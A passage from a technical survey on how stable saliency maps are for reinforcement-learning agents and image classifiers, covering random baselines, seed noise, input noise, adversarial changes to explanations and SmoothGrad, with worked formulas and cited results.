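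Another random network might have 8% or 25% of its saliency on the ball, so the baseline should include several random networks. These require no training, so a researcher can easily generate 19 and score them on the same probe set. If the trained agent were no different from another random draw, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest share of the 20. Plotting the random networks' range next to the training curve would also show when the curve first leaves that range.

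Besides using shares, a researcher can control for changes in the size of the weights by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. This destroys what the agent learned but keeps the same set of values. An object's share can also fall below the baseline, which may mean that the agent has learned to ignore something conspicuous. A curve that assumes the untrained agent has no saliency would not show this.

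### Agents that start from earlier weights

Agents can also start from trained weights. In *Dex*, Erickson and Zhao (2017) trained agents on levels of Open Hexagon, a game in which the player rotates a small triangle around the centre of the screen to avoid incoming walls. The reward is the number of seconds survived. They first trained one agent per level from random weights for an hour, or roughly 150,000 steps. They then trained the weights from each level for another hour on the next, usually harder, level.

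Erickson and Zhao drew gradient maps for each agent's most likely action. The maps of agents that had continued from an earlier level resembled the maps of their starting weights more than those of agents trained from scratch on the same level. They suggest that the extra training left much of the original network intact. If so, a saliency map can reflect an agent's history as well as its current task.

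The rewards help to judge this explanation. These are the average survival times in seconds for three of the levels:

| Level | Earlier weights, before further training | After further training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 18.34 | 18.31 | 87.06 |
| b3 | 8.22 | 66.32 | 41.17 |
| b4 | 5.30 | 26.75 | 8.11 |

On level a2, the extra hour brought no improvement, so little change in the map would be unsurprising. Levels b3 and b4 are more interesting because the agents became much better at the game there. If their maps were similar before and after, that would suggest they improved by refining what they already responded to.

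However, the evidence is limited because Erickson and Zhao compared the maps by eye, showed one state for each of two sets of levels, and did not repeat the training runs. For agents trained from scratch, they kept the weights from the best single episode. If they did the same after further training, some of the weights may come from early in the extra hour, before they could change much.

Another of their agents also shows why a baseline is needed. After an hour of training on the hardest level, b7, it survived for 2.08 seconds on average, compared with 2.30 for random play. Yet its saliency map had a clear pattern, highlighting irrelevant areas and hardly any of the player or nearby walls. Without the scores, a viewer might mistake this for a strange strategy, even though the agent had learned almost nothing useful.

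To measure how much of a trained agent's saliency map comes from its starting weights, a researcher could compare it with the maps produced by the agent's own starting network and by other agents' starting networks. The architecture and the image affect all these comparisons, so they should raise every similarity by about the same amount. If the trained agent's map is consistently more similar to its own starting map than to the others, the extra similarity comes from its particular initial weights.

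## How much saliency changes when training is repeated with another seed

Two agents that differ only in their training seed may play equally well but have different saliency maps for the same screen. Seed noise is the spread of these maps across many networks trained with different seeds.

### Measuring seed noise

To measure seed noise, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, train many networks and compute a map of the same image from each. At every pixel, they take the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the networks. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two resulting maps:

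$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \mu \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

Suppose half of all Pong agents follow the ball and the other half follow the opponent's paddle. Their saliency scores for these two objects are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The mean and standard deviation are both (1, 1), so their ratio is 1.

The ratio also predicts how similar two networks' maps are. The deviations of independently trained networks from the mean map are unrelated, so only the mean contributes to the average overlap between two maps. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape and 0 for maps with no overlap, is therefore roughly

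$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

A ratio of 1 gives 0.5, which is correct for the Pong agents because two agents picked at random have identical maps half the time and non-overlapping maps the other half. A ratio of 3 gives 0.9.

Pure noise gives a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ networks, because averaging a few random maps does not cancel the noise completely. That is 0.18 for 30 networks and 0.58 for three. Taking absolute values raises the ratio more. The absolute value of Gaussian noise has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60 times the original standard deviation, so the ratio is 1.32 even if the networks have nothing in common. Agent studies often use absolute scores, and for those it is better to subtract each map's average before computing the ratio.

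### Thirty image classifiers

In their main experiment, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on photographs from ten classes. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. But the gradient maps of their logits had an average signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. By the formula above, the cosine similarity of two copies' maps is about 0.26. Across three network designs and two sets of photographs, the average ratio for gradients ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

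They then tested more elaborate methods. These are the results for the same ten classes of photographs:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
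| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline input backwards through the network. Only Grad-CAM had ratios clearly above 1. Its maps are coarse, so they can contain less fine-grained noise. Standard Grad-CAM also discards negative scores, which raises the ratio as taking absolute values does. On the other set of photographs, top-layer Grad-CAM scored between 0.82 and 1.59, a range that includes the 1.32 for absolute noise.

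SHAP did worst, despite its theoretical justification. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method may have more seed noise because it is good at picking out the features that a particular network uses. A low ratio is therefore a reason not to generalise from one network, but it does not show that the map misrepresents that network.

They tested the effect of network design by training 20 small classifiers of clothing images for each design. Wider layers raised the ratio, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, as expected if the noise from different filters averages out. Extra layers lowered it, and adding nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, lowered it most. A network with one linear layer had a much higher ratio, probably because its training has essentially one best solution, which every seed approaches. Typical Atari agents have only three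 convolutional layers, fewer than ResNet18, but they are also nonlinear.

### Initial weights and the order of the data

Seed noise can come from the initial weights or from the order of the training data. To separate the two, Woerl and colleagues trained a set of networks that all started from the same weights. The ratio was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initial weights varied. This corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.33 to only 0.41, so most of the noise must come from the rest of training, chiefly the order of the data. But the same design had a ratio of 0.59 in the main experiment, so unexplained differences between sets of networks were almost as large as the effect of fixing the weights.

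In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, or only in dropout (randomly switching off units during training). For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same example, they counted how many of the most salient inputs the two shared. On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights shared the fewest, and varying everything at once made little further difference. On two image datasets, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects. The tabular and image networks also had different designs, so the type of data may not be the reason for this difference.

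For agents, this means fixing the initial weights would not remove seed noise. It would also tie every result to one arbitrary starting point.

### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks leaves the mean map $\mu$ unchanged and divides the standard deviation at each pixel by $\sqrt{n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the averaged map is therefore

$$\mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}_1$$

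Raising the ratio from 0.59 to 3 requires averaging the maps of $n = (3/0.59)^2 \approx 26$ networks. Raising it from 0.44 to 3 requires 47. Guo and colleagues averaged the maps of five agents in their comparison with human gaze, which would raise a ratio of 0.59 to 1.3.

The average describes what this kind of training typically produces on this task, and it may not fit any individual network. In the Pong example, the averaged map gives the ball and the opponent's paddle equal saliency, although every agent uses only one of them. An agent's own map is more useful for predicting whether that agent would fail without the ball, even if the method is noisy across seeds. Averaging also does not remove biases that all the networks share, such as those caused by their architecture.

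Averaging the networks' signed gradient maps gives exactly the gradient map of an ensemble that averages their logits, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. This isn't true of absolute gradients, since taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

Apicella and colleagues advise publishing a measure of spread with every averaged map, such as how often each input is among the most salient. In the Pong example, the ball would be the most salient object in 50% of the agents, which the averaged map alone does not show.

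### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied seed noise because they hope to use saliency maps to find signs of disease. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) retrained networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a saliency map came from. Their consistency score is 100% if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0% if it is always right. SHAP maps scored about 33%, so the classifier was right about 83% of the time. Integrated gradients scored 17%.

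They also applied SHAP to models that recognise handwritten digits. Single neural networks scored between 0% and 7% for consistency, but support vector machines, whose training has one best solution, scored 94%. Since the saliency method was the same, this suggests the inconsistency comes largely from the networks. But the score exaggerates how different the maps look. If one network always gave a corner pixel slightly more saliency than the other, the classifier could tell their maps apart every time, and the consistency would be 0% even if the maps were otherwise identical.

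In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise nine diagnoses from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with ten seeds per diagnosis. For most of the 12 methods they tested, saliency maps from different seeds had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. The average was lowest for Guided Grad-CAM, at 0.29, and highest for SmoothGrad, at 0.82. Agreement between seeds varied most for Grad-CAM, which was the most stable method in Woerl and colleagues' tests, so a ranking of methods from one field may not hold in another.

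When Arends and colleagues replaced all the weights of one network with random ones, SmoothGrad's maps stayed partly correlated with the originals. Some of the agreement between seeds behind its high score therefore probably comes from the shape of the heartbeat itself. An edge detector would have no seed noise because it ignores the network, so low seed noise is a strength only if the method's maps also depend on what the network learned.

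*Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found poor agreement between the saliency maps of ten networks that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. None of the six saliency methods reached 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the networks were only 75% accurate, and 76% of the people in the dataset were healthy, so always answering "healthy" would have done about as well. Maps from networks that have learned little can't be expected to agree. Shi and colleagues recognise that maps may also differ because the networks learned different features, and they compare ranks instead of raw scores to reduce this effect, but ranks also change when networks rely on different regions.

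### Why seeds may matter more for agents

Small early differences between seeds can grow in reinforcement learning because an agent's training data depend on its own actions, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs whatever its seed. Suppose one Breakout agent happens to break through the left side of the wall and another through the right. Each gets a burst of reward, returns to the same side more often, and trains on more frames with a tunnel there. Both may reach the same score with different strategies and different saliency maps.

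Saliency can differ between seeds even when the training data are identical. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks from different seeds to copy the decisions of an optimal taxi driver in a small simulated city. They compared the networks' behaviour with a model checker, a program that works through every situation an agent can reach. On a task of five taxi jobs, 82 networks behaved identically, but ranking each network's ten inputs by gradient saliency gave different orders.

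Saliency rankings differed modestly among the 21 networks for which the study lists them. The same four inputs ranked highest in every network: the taxi's two coordinates, its fuel and a flag for whether the episode was over. The order varied mainly among the less salient inputs. The flag always ranked first, although it presumably stays the same until the last step and so can't explain any choice before then.

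The rankings also averaged saliency over every state in the simulation, including many that the 82 networks never reach. In those states, the networks may well choose different actions. Repeating the ranking on only the states they reach would show how much saliency differs when behaviour is the same.

Gross and colleagues found differences between the networks that did not show up in the original task. They raised the number of jobs to seven for five of the networks that had behaved identically. Two never finished, one always did, and the other two succeeded 18% and 94% of the time. The researchers did not test whether saliency could have predicted which networks would fail.

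### Unstable method or different agents?

The first step in telling an unstable method from a real difference between agents is to measure all the agents on a shared probe set, with an equal number of states from each agent's games. The probe set can also be split in half as a check. If an agent has an unusually high ball share on only one half, the difference comes from the choice of states.

A difference that appears in both halves comes from the agent's network, but it may not affect behaviour. The second step is to alter the ball for every agent, for example by hiding it for a few frames, and measure how much reward each one loses. Suppose the ball has 50% of the saliency in agent A and 20% in agent B. If hiding the ball costs A 15 points and B only 5, the saliency maps probably reflect a real difference between the agents. If both lose 10 points, the difference in saliency is not visible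 in their play. Either the saliency method is unstable, or A can use something else in place of the ball, such as the opponent's paddle. Hiding both objects would distinguish these cases.

A researcher with many agents can correlate each agent's saliency share with its loss of reward. The two-ball Pong experiment of Beylier and colleagues would suit this analysis, but they compare ball choices between versions of the game, not between agents within a version. If the agents in one version with more saliency on the second ball also chose it more often, the spread in saliency between seeds would at least partly reflect real differences in behaviour. With the 20 agents they tested per version, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

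### Differences between algorithms and between seeds

Beylier and colleagues provide the best evidence that some saliency results for agents hold across seeds. For each of the four Atari games, they computed the distance between every two of their 40 agents' saliency profiles, and ranked all 780 distances from smallest to largest. The statistic $R$ compares the average rank of distances between agents of different algorithms with the average rank within the same algorithm:

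$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{M/2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of distances. $R$ is 1 if every distance between algorithms is larger than every distance within an algorithm, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. $R$ was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. For the two versions of Pong with a second ball, with 50 agents each, $R$ was 0.97. We can therefore infer a lot about an agent's profile from its algorithm or rewards, whatever its seed.

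$R$ uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of a difference. If the ball's share were between 30.0% and 30.1% under one algorithm and between 30.5% and 30.6% under another, $R$ would be 1, even though the difference is too small to matter. In Breakout the difference is large, with the bricks' share about three times as high under DQN and QR-DQN as under A2C and PPO.

To test for significance, Beylier and colleagues shuffled the group labels 99 times and recalculated $R$ each time. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements, including the real one, with an $R$ at least as high as the real one. All five tests gave the lowest possible value, 1/100. The paper's figures mark these results as p < 0.01, although p is exactly 0.01. More shuffles would probably give much lower p-values, since an $R$ of 0.8 or more is very unlikely with random labels.

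### Why sums over objects can be more stable

These profiles add up saliency over whole objects, which can remove much of the noise in pixel maps. Suppose that each of an object's $n$ pixels has an average score $m$ and independent seed noise with standard deviation $s$. The sum has an average of $nm$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,s$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{nm}{\sqrt{n}\,s} = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{m}{s}$$

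Summing over an object of 100 pixels raises a per-pixel ratio of 0.59 to 5.9. The sum can be even more stable if the noise only moves saliency around within the object. For example, if one agent locates the ball by its left edge and another by its right edge, their pixel maps differ but the ball's total may be the same. Averaging over a probe set reduces the noise further.

The group maximum varies more between networks than the group mean, because it depends on a single pixel. For 100 independent Gaussian scores, each with a standard deviation of $s$ between networks, the maximum has a standard deviation of about 0.43$s$, compared with 0.1$s$ for the mean.

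Summing helps much less if the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every two pixels of the object, the ratio for 100 pixels is 1.8 instead of 5.9, and adding more pixels cannot raise it above 1.9. Such noise arises when some agents follow the ball and others the opponent's paddle, because the saliency of all the ball's pixels then rises or falls together. A researcher would want to keep this variation, since it reflects which object an agent uses.

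Studies outside reinforcement learning also find that results for regions can be stable when training is repeated. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, correlations between different models' region scores stayed similar when the models were retrained from other seeds, although individual maps can vary. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021) reports robust relevance estimates for brain regions over 20 training runs, each with a different sample of 10,000 scans.

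Grouping does not help if the networks have learned nothing in common. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select molecular signs of heat stress in corals. When only the seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random choices would, while a standard statistical test selected the same features every time. The paper therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the proteins, as a group, mattered more than another group of features.

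### Counting agents instead of states

A saliency study may measure thousands of states, but the sample size for a claim about an algorithm is the number of agents. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding policies, with three training runs each, and used perturbations to measure what each policy's behaviour depended on. The first way gave effects of 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063, and the second gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Every effect was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only one policy the second way could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect.

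Training more agents also lets a study estimate an average more precisely. If the ball's share of saliency varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average share is about ±12 points with three agents, ±3.6 with ten and ±1.4 with fifty. With this spread, Beylier and colleagues' experiments, which used three agents per condition, could detect a change as large as the effect of replay memory on the bricks' share, but not a change of a few points.

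Choosing which agents to show can introduce a further bias. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary between seeds, warns that selecting seeds can amount to making many comparisons and reporting only some. Likewise, if a researcher trains ten agents and publishes only the clearest saliency map, readers can't tell whether the other nine maps looked similar. Plotting a separate curve for every agent avoids this and shows whether the agents fall into distinct groups.

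## How much saliency changes when the input is noisy

Unlike retraining with another seed, input noise leaves the network's weights fixed and changes only the observation, by too little to alter its meaning. For example, a pixel might flicker, or a sensor's reading of a joint angle might be off by a fraction of a degree. The agent usually takes the same action as before, but its saliency map can look completely different.

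### A small step across a kink

Suppose an agent's value estimate is the larger of two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first input affects the output. Raising the second input by 0.02, to 1.01, increases the output by just 1% but changes the gradient to (0, 1).

Neural networks can easily contain functions like this, because most of them use ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the small step switches that ReLU off.

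For a smooth function, the change in the gradient after a small shift $\delta$ is approximately

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The change in the output depends mainly on the slope, while the change in the gradient depends on the curvature, so one can be tiny while the other is large. The maximum function has all its curvature in the kink at $x_1 = x_2$. If we round off the kink by using $0.01 \ln(e^{100x_1} + e^{100x_2})$ instead, the same step takes the gradient from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73). Each score changes by 0.46, close to the 0.39 that the Hessian predicts, and the output again rises by only 0.01.

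The effect on a saliency curve depends on which groups the inputs belong to. If both inputs belong to the ball, the ball's summed saliency and group maximum stay at 1. If the second input belongs to the opponent's paddle, the ball's share drops from 100% to 0%.

Averaging saliency over states makes a curve much steadier. Suppose $x_1 - x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 over a probe set, so the first input has all the saliency in half of the states. Raising $x_2$ by 0.02 in every state moves the gradient from the first input to the second in only 1% of them, and the first input's average share falls from 50% to 49%. A training curve can therefore be stable even if single maps are not. Each point on a curve within an episode comes from one state, so that curve is not steadied by averaging.

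### Why gradient maps look speckled

Gradient maps often have bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant. One possible reason is that the network's function has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. *SmoothGrad* shows how the derivatives for one pixel of a photograph change as the whole image moves towards a slightly noisy copy. The original and the copy look identical to a person, and the network classifies every image in between correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuate strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. This is a single example, but ordinary training does not require a network's derivatives to vary smoothly.

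Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suggest that networks fail to filter out irrelevant inputs. If such an input contributes to a hidden unit whose value is positive, the ReLU lets its effect through and the gradient is nonzero. To test this, they replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. The trained network was about as accurate as usual, but its gradient was still nonzero on the patch, which contained no information about the class.

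They also deleted hidden activations in 100 images. Deleting activations at the object's position hurt the correct class more than deleting those in the background. By eye, however, the network seemed to pass on background features about as readily as object features.

The speckles may also be accurate, and the network may respond to scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues regard the random patch as evidence against this, but the experiment does not rule it out. A gradient measures whether the output would change if the patch changed, and a network can respond to a patch that has never helped it. The map would then show the network's sensitivity correctly, and would mislead only readers who took sensitivity as a sign of usefulness. Kim and colleagues also caution that irrelevant features may not account for all the noise.

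Adding noise to the input could help separate these explanations. Speckles that come from kinks should move when the image changes slightly, whereas an irrelevant input with a steady influence should keep its score. Comparing the saliency maps of several noisy copies of one Atari frame would show how many speckles stay in place.

### Changes designed to alter the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to a photograph that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. They used 512 photographs that a pretrained classifier had labelled correctly, and limited how far each pixel could move. Over 300 small steps, one attack lowered the scores of the most salient pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass. A third pushed saliency towards a chosen region. In a picture of a truck,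 it moved the saliency to a cloud above the truck, and the network still predicted a truck.

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so it gives no direction for finding input changes that alter the saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched on a smoothed version of the network, and the changes they found also altered the original network's saliency maps.

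For comparison, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated maps of a typical 50,000-pixel photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so this change is less drastic than it sounds. The overall shape of the maps also changed little under random noise, so saliency summed over a large object may be fairly stable. The designed changes had a much larger effect, though integrated gradients were the least affected.

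Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference with an output of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, where a change $\delta$ alters every gradient score by the same fraction:

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose $d$ inputs have equal weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and each input moves by $\varepsilon$. If the change is designed so that every movement pushes the output in the same direction, the total effect, $w \cdot \delta$, is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the directions are random, the movements mostly cancel and the total is typically about $\varepsilon$ in size. For an 80-by-80 frame, the designed change is about 80 times as effective as a random one. This advantage grows with the number of inputs, which fits the finding that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 inputs each, were harder to attack than large photographs. Atari frames are closer in size to CIFAR-10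 images than to those photographs.

The formula scales all scores equally and leaves each score's share of the total unchanged, so it cannot explain saliency moving from a truck to a cloud. Such a move requires several hidden units that bend or switch at different points, as in the example with the maximum.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency maps before and after the input change can both be correct. Each map measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the abrupt difference between them comes from the network itself. For an agent in an ordinary game, random noise is a more relevant test than designed changes, which matter when somebody could tamper with the agent's camera.

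### A shift that the network cancels

Some maps change even when every value inside the network stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* adds a constant $m$ to the input and adjusts the first layer to compensate. If a unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, replacing its constant term $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ gives

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, and the gradient is also unchanged.

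The toy agent's logit was $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is 1.5 at (1, 1). Gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 0.5. Subtracting 1 from both inputs and adding 1.5 to the logit to compensate moves the observation to (0, 0) and keeps the logit at 1.5, but both scores become zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also gives zero for both inputs. If the baseline shifts with the observation, to (−1, −1), integrated gradients gives 1 and 0.5 again.

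*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests this on handwritten digits by shifting the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps before and after the shift, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline also gave the same maps, because the baseline shifted with the input. Its maps did change when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. A checkerboard added to the input appeared in the saliency map even though the network cancelled it exactly.

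In defence of the failing methods, their scores are relative to zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the scores measure different things. For example, gradient times input gives no credit to the black background of an Atari frame encoded from 0 to 1, but gives no credit to white objects when the encoding runs from −1 to 0. The problem is that a heatmap doesn't show which colour its scores are relative to.

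The input encoding can change during training. If a robot's software subtracts a running average from each sensor reading, zero may correspond to a different joint angle at every checkpoint. A plot of gradient-times-input saliency over training would then mix changes in the average with changes in what the agent has learned.

### Settings and random draws

The settings a researcher chooses can also change the saliency map, even if the input stays the same. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 photographs. For occlusion, the most important setting is the size of the covering square. They demonstrated this with a tennis ball on a plain background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map because they hid too little of the ball. When it was 19 pixels wide, large squares gave a salient region bigger than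 the ball.

In Breakout, the ball covers a few pixels and the wall covers a large part of the screen. A small square may miss the importance of the wall, and a large one spreads the ball's saliency over its surroundings. The ratio of the ball's saliency to the wall's therefore depends partly on the size of the square, so a study should report results for several sizes.

Almost identical maps can also differ in how accurately they locate the main object. When Bansal and colleagues changed a 53-pixel square by one pixel, the maps stayed almost the same, but the location error varied by about 10% of its average for the two ordinary classifiers.

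LIME gave different maps for the same trained network when only the random seed for its masks changed. In an insertion test averaged over all the photographs, changing the number of patches had 130 times as much effect as changing this seed, but averaging cancels many of the random errors in individual maps. Those errors remain in a curve of saliency over an episode. LIME may also divide each frame into patches differently, so the ball's score can jump because the ball has joined a larger patch.

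### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad deals with fluctuating gradients by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

When the gradient of the maximum function is averaged over noisy copies of the input, the first input's score is the fraction of copies in which it is the larger of the two. At (1.00, 0.99), the difference between the noisy inputs has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the expected score is $\Phi(0.01/(\sigma\sqrt2))$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed gradient is about (0.53, 0.47).

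| Noise $\sigma$ | Smoothed gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | At (1.00, 1.01) | Change in first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.01 |

More noise makes the map more stable but moves it further from the original gradient. It also lowers the group maximum, from 1 to 0.53 at $\sigma = 0.1$, while the sum stays at 1.

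The better answer depends on the question. (1, 0) is correct for changes of less than 0.01, while (0.53, 0.47) is the average effect of a tiny change when both inputs already fluctuate by about 0.1. (0.53, 0.47) is also the exact gradient of a different function, the average output over noisy inputs. That average is 1.05 at this point, whereas the agent's own output is 1.00.

Based on visual inspection of the maps, *SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. Similar settings are still in use. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses 10% noise and 50 copies.

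Fifty copies may be too few to measure a curve. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the first score has a standard error of 0.07, more than twice its distance from 0.50. Two runs could easily rank the inputs in opposite orders. Distinguishing 0.53 from 0.50 at two standard errors would take about 1,250 copies. Using the same noise samples for every frame or checkpoint would make comparisons more precise, because much of the random error would be shared.

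### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, ask whether smoothing also makes maps depend less on the training data. They measure how far a network's map is from the average over many possible training sets, and how much this distance can change when one of the $n$ training examples is replaced by another. For plain gradients, they prove an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/(n-1)$. SmoothGrad multiplies this bound by

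$$\left(\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the network's weights, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the learning rate. Ye and Farnia's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it weaker. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29%, not by half.

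The distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient is also provably at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ inputs, where $\Lambda$ depends on the weights. Both results are upper limits, so they do not prove that every increase in noise improves stability or worsens fidelity. The theorem assumes a fixed training set, which an agent that learns from its own play does not have.

Ye and Farnia trained two copies of a large image classifier on separate halves of ImageNet, with 500,000 photographs each. They smoothed each saliency map by averaging over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. Smoothing raised the structural similarity of the two networks' gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227. It also raised the number of shared pixels among each map's 500 most salient from about 58 to 109 (intersection over union rose from 0.061 to 0.122), though most still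 differed. For Grad-CAM, smoothing slightly lowered the structural similarity, from 0.872 to 0.846.

Greater similarity between saliency maps can also be misleading, because smoothing can increase it without any change to the networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one, trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. As they averaged over more noisy copies of the input, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps. It is therefore safer to show results both with and without smoothing when comparing seeds or training algorithms. Averaging maps over several networks, as Woerl and colleagues did, targets seed noise more directly but requires training all of them.

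Ye and Farnia also point out that stability with respect to training data does not imply resistance to designed changes in the input.

### Noise on one frame and noise during play

For an agent, the simplest noise test keeps the state fixed. For each state $x$ in a probe set $X$, the researcher adds $K$ random disturbances and averages the change in a group's saliency share $s_G$:

$$D_G = \frac{1}{|X|K}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|s_G(x + \varepsilon_k) - s_G(x)\big|$$

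The test should also compute saliency for the same output with and without noise. If the noise makes the agent prefer left over right, the test should still use the logit for right. An agent with memory needs the memory vector from the undisturbed recording, or noise in earlier frames will affect the result.

Recording the action probabilities makes the result easier to interpret. If they barely move while the ball's share changes a lot, the agent has probably crossed a kink, as in the example with the maximum. If the probabilities also change a lot, the noise may have changed the agent's decision, and the new map could describe that decision correctly.

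*STACHE* (2025) tests how stable the agent's decision itself is. It searches for changes to named features of a state, such as the agent's position or direction, that leave the action the same, and for the smallest changes that alter it. In a grid world, this revealed an agent that would turn towards a wall if its orientation changed. Testing saliency only under disturbances that preserve the action would show how much the saliency map can change while the decision stays the same.

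Noise during play has a further effect, because one different action changes all the states that follow. A Breakout agent that misses the ball once will next see a new ball and one life fewer. Let $A(X)$ be the average saliency share on clean observations of the states $X$, and $\tilde A(X)$ the average on noisy observations of the same states. If $X_0$ are the states from a clean game and $X_1$ those from a noisy game, the total change is

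$$\tilde A(X_1) - A(X_0) = \big[\tilde A(X_0) - A(X_0)\big] + \big[\tilde A(X_1) - \tilde A(X_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the direct effect of noise on the map, and the second is the effect of reaching different states. Suppose the ball's share of saliency is 40% in clean play and 25% in noisy play. If adding noise to the clean game's frames lowers the share to 36%, the direct effect is 4 percentage points and the other 11 come from reaching different states. Without this fixed-state test, a researcher might attribute all 15 points to an unstable saliency method.

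### Training agents to have cleaner gradients

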